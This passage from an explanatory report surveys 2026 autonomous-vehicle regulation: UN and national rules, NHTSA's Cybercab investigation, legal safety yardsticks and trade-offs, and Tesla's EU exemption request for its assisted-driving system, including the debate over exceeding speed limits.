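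The UN forum also produced a global technical regulation with similar content, written so that countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles can use it. NHTSA asked in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) whether the draft was feasible, whether it conflicted with American standards and whether it would hinder innovation. Countries in that agreement are expected to start the process of adopting such a regulation, but can decline if they explain why. American companies therefore don't yet need a federal regulator to approve a safety case.

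California adds a permit system, whose rules have long required a company to certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. The vehicles must be designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it makes someone safer. The state can also restrict a permit quickly, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. Since July 2026, police have been able to report a driverless car's traffic violations to the company and the state.

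China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the country is basing its national rules on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but they also make it easier for a developer to train a system to meet the provisions rather than to drive safely in general.

### The Cybercab investigation

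Tesla began offering rides in its two-seat Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day, NHTSA said it was looking into whether the car fully complied with federal rules, since it lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal they typically require. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as an investigation, which is in effect an audit of Tesla's own certification that the car complies.

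The question is whether Tesla was entitled to certify this equipment. The answer doesn't depend on whether the policy waits for safe gaps, how Tesla trained it or what its reward function penalises, so a Cybercab could pass or fail regardless of how well it drives. If the cars drive badly, NHTSA can open a separate defect investigation, as it did with Waymo, but it would need evidence from the road.

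### What the legal yardsticks mean

The "competent and careful" standard comes from the law on human drivers. British law, for example, defines dangerous driving as driving that falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies this standard to one driver on one occasion, but an authority that approves a driving policy has to apply it to millions of journeys.

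A manufacturer could compare the system's behaviour with a careful driver's, for example by asking whether that driver would have taken the same gap, or it could compare crash rates. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows either approach or both. Manufacturers must explain their choice, and the guidance favours neither approach.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on average, and drunk, speeding or distracted drivers cause half of those crashes while driving a tenth of the miles. The remaining drivers crash about 2.2 times per million miles. A car that crashes three times per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

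| Yardstick | Where it appears | How it applies to a turn into a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | UN Regulation 185, British Act | Fails if such a driver would have waited |
| No unreasonable risk | UN, EU and US federal law | Depends on the chance and severity of a crash, and on what society accepts |
| Acceptably low risk of an infraction | British Act | Fails if such turns break traffic law too often |
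| No foreseeable and preventable accidents | Older EU guidelines on exemptions | Fails if the car causes a crash that waiting would have prevented |
| Equipment standards | US federal law | Doesn't examine the turn |

None of these requires a car never to crash. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would remove collisions from the UN guidance's examples of failures to meet the requirements, because a car can't avoid some collisions and doesn't cause others. This is reasonable, but it would let manufacturers argue about blame after each crash. An authority would still need to count every collision to notice a car that others hit unusually often.

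### How much delay a car must accept

None of these laws specifies how many seconds a car should wait to avoid a given risk. Regulation 185 comes closest because it requires a car to avoid both unreasonable risk and unreasonable disruption to traffic.

In April 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance on what counts as disruption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says the change would make clear that normal interaction is allowed even when other road users have to adapt their speed. One of its examples is waiting at an unprotected turn, so a car that waits 20 seconds for a large gap would not break the rule. The guidance doesn't say when waiting becomes unreasonable, but waiting ten minutes at a junction with regular safe gaps presumably would be.

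The European Commission's older guidelines are stricter: an automated vehicle must not cause any accident that is foreseeable and preventable. Taken literally, this rule would require the car at the left turn to wait however long the queue behind it became, since waiting would prevent the crash. Driving more slowly would also prevent almost any crash, so an authority has to read some limit into "preventable" for cars to be able to move at all.

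Regulators can defensibly leave out a number, because the right wait depends on the road, the weather and who might get hurt. But a reward function has to contain numbers, so the company's engineers choose them when the law doesn't. The authority sees the result only if it tests the car in situations where waiting would cause a long delay. Authorities could ask manufacturers to report how the smallest gap their car accepts changes as the expected wait gets longer. This would show the trade-off between safety and delay without prescribing it or requiring the company to publish its reward function.

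### Tesla's request for an exemption

Tesla's application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, raises this question about speed. The product is driver assistance, so it falls under UN Regulation 171 rather than the rules for automated driving systems. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex says drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control".

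Tesla's system conflicts with parts of Regulation 171, but Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an exemption for new technology that offers a comparable level of safety. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system under this exemption on 10 April 2026. Other member states can accept the Dutch approval for their own roads, and the Netherlands has asked the EU to extend it to all of them.

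In Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its evidence, the company argues that its neural network finds a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which makes it incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulation. It asks for permission to do five things:

1. Start manoeuvres on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can monitor the driver.
2. Do the same on other roads.
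3. Start manoeuvres even if the system has detected or warned about an inattentive driver.
4. Exceed the regulation's limits on sideways acceleration.
5. In certain cases, exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

The argument from optimisation is weak, because how a car chooses its path doesn't determine whether it can obey a limit. Separate software could act like a safety layer, capping the car's speed or blocking a lane change while the driver looks away. Tesla already combines its network with a fixed procedure of this kind, which slows the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings.

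Tesla's better argument is that some limits prevent safe manoeuvres. A policy trained without a limit may also drive worse if engineers add one later, though they could retrain it with the limit in place. Either way, the exemption requires evidence that the car is as safe without the limit as an approved system is with it.

Tesla reports rates of major collisions 40% to 69% lower than for its cars driven manually with active safety features, but acknowledges that these comparisons don't control for weather, congestion or time of day. In Europe, its engineering vehicles drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. Those cars had Tesla's own test drivers on board, and with only that many miles driven, the true rate could still be as high as about one such collision per 264,000 miles.

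Tesla says its system already exceeds 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration far less often than human drivers do. This suggests that the system drives smoothly, but also that the limit would rarely constrain it.

The strongest objections concern speed. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* reports that France's transport minister rejected the system in July because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster. Sweden asked the EU to refuse approval unless Tesla removes the option to set a speed above the limit. A Brussels pedestrian group recorded speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

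Tesla's evidence comes from 708 samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This shows that the car conforms to other drivers, but it doesn't show that the speed is safe. The same car has almost twice as much kinetic energy at 70 km/h as at 50 km/h, and the danger to a pedestrian it hits is no lower because other cars were also speeding. Matching traffic may reduce conflicts between vehicles on a motorway, but that argument doesn't apply on a residential street.

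Countries that have approved the system say the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. This makes the driver liable for fines but doesn't slow the car down. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that as assistance becomes more capable, drivers pay less attention and become a weaker check on the car. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC also objects to letting a committee extend a single national approval to the whole EU behind closed doors.

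France softened its position in September and allowed road tests. Engineers at UTAC, the French vehicle-testing body, are doing their own evaluation of two Teslas instead of relying only on the company's data.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supportive states to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Three more would be enough only if the 15 together met the population requirement.

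The committee has repeatedly discussed the request without voting. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee's next meeting had moved to 15 December. The draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described the vote as only a possibility.
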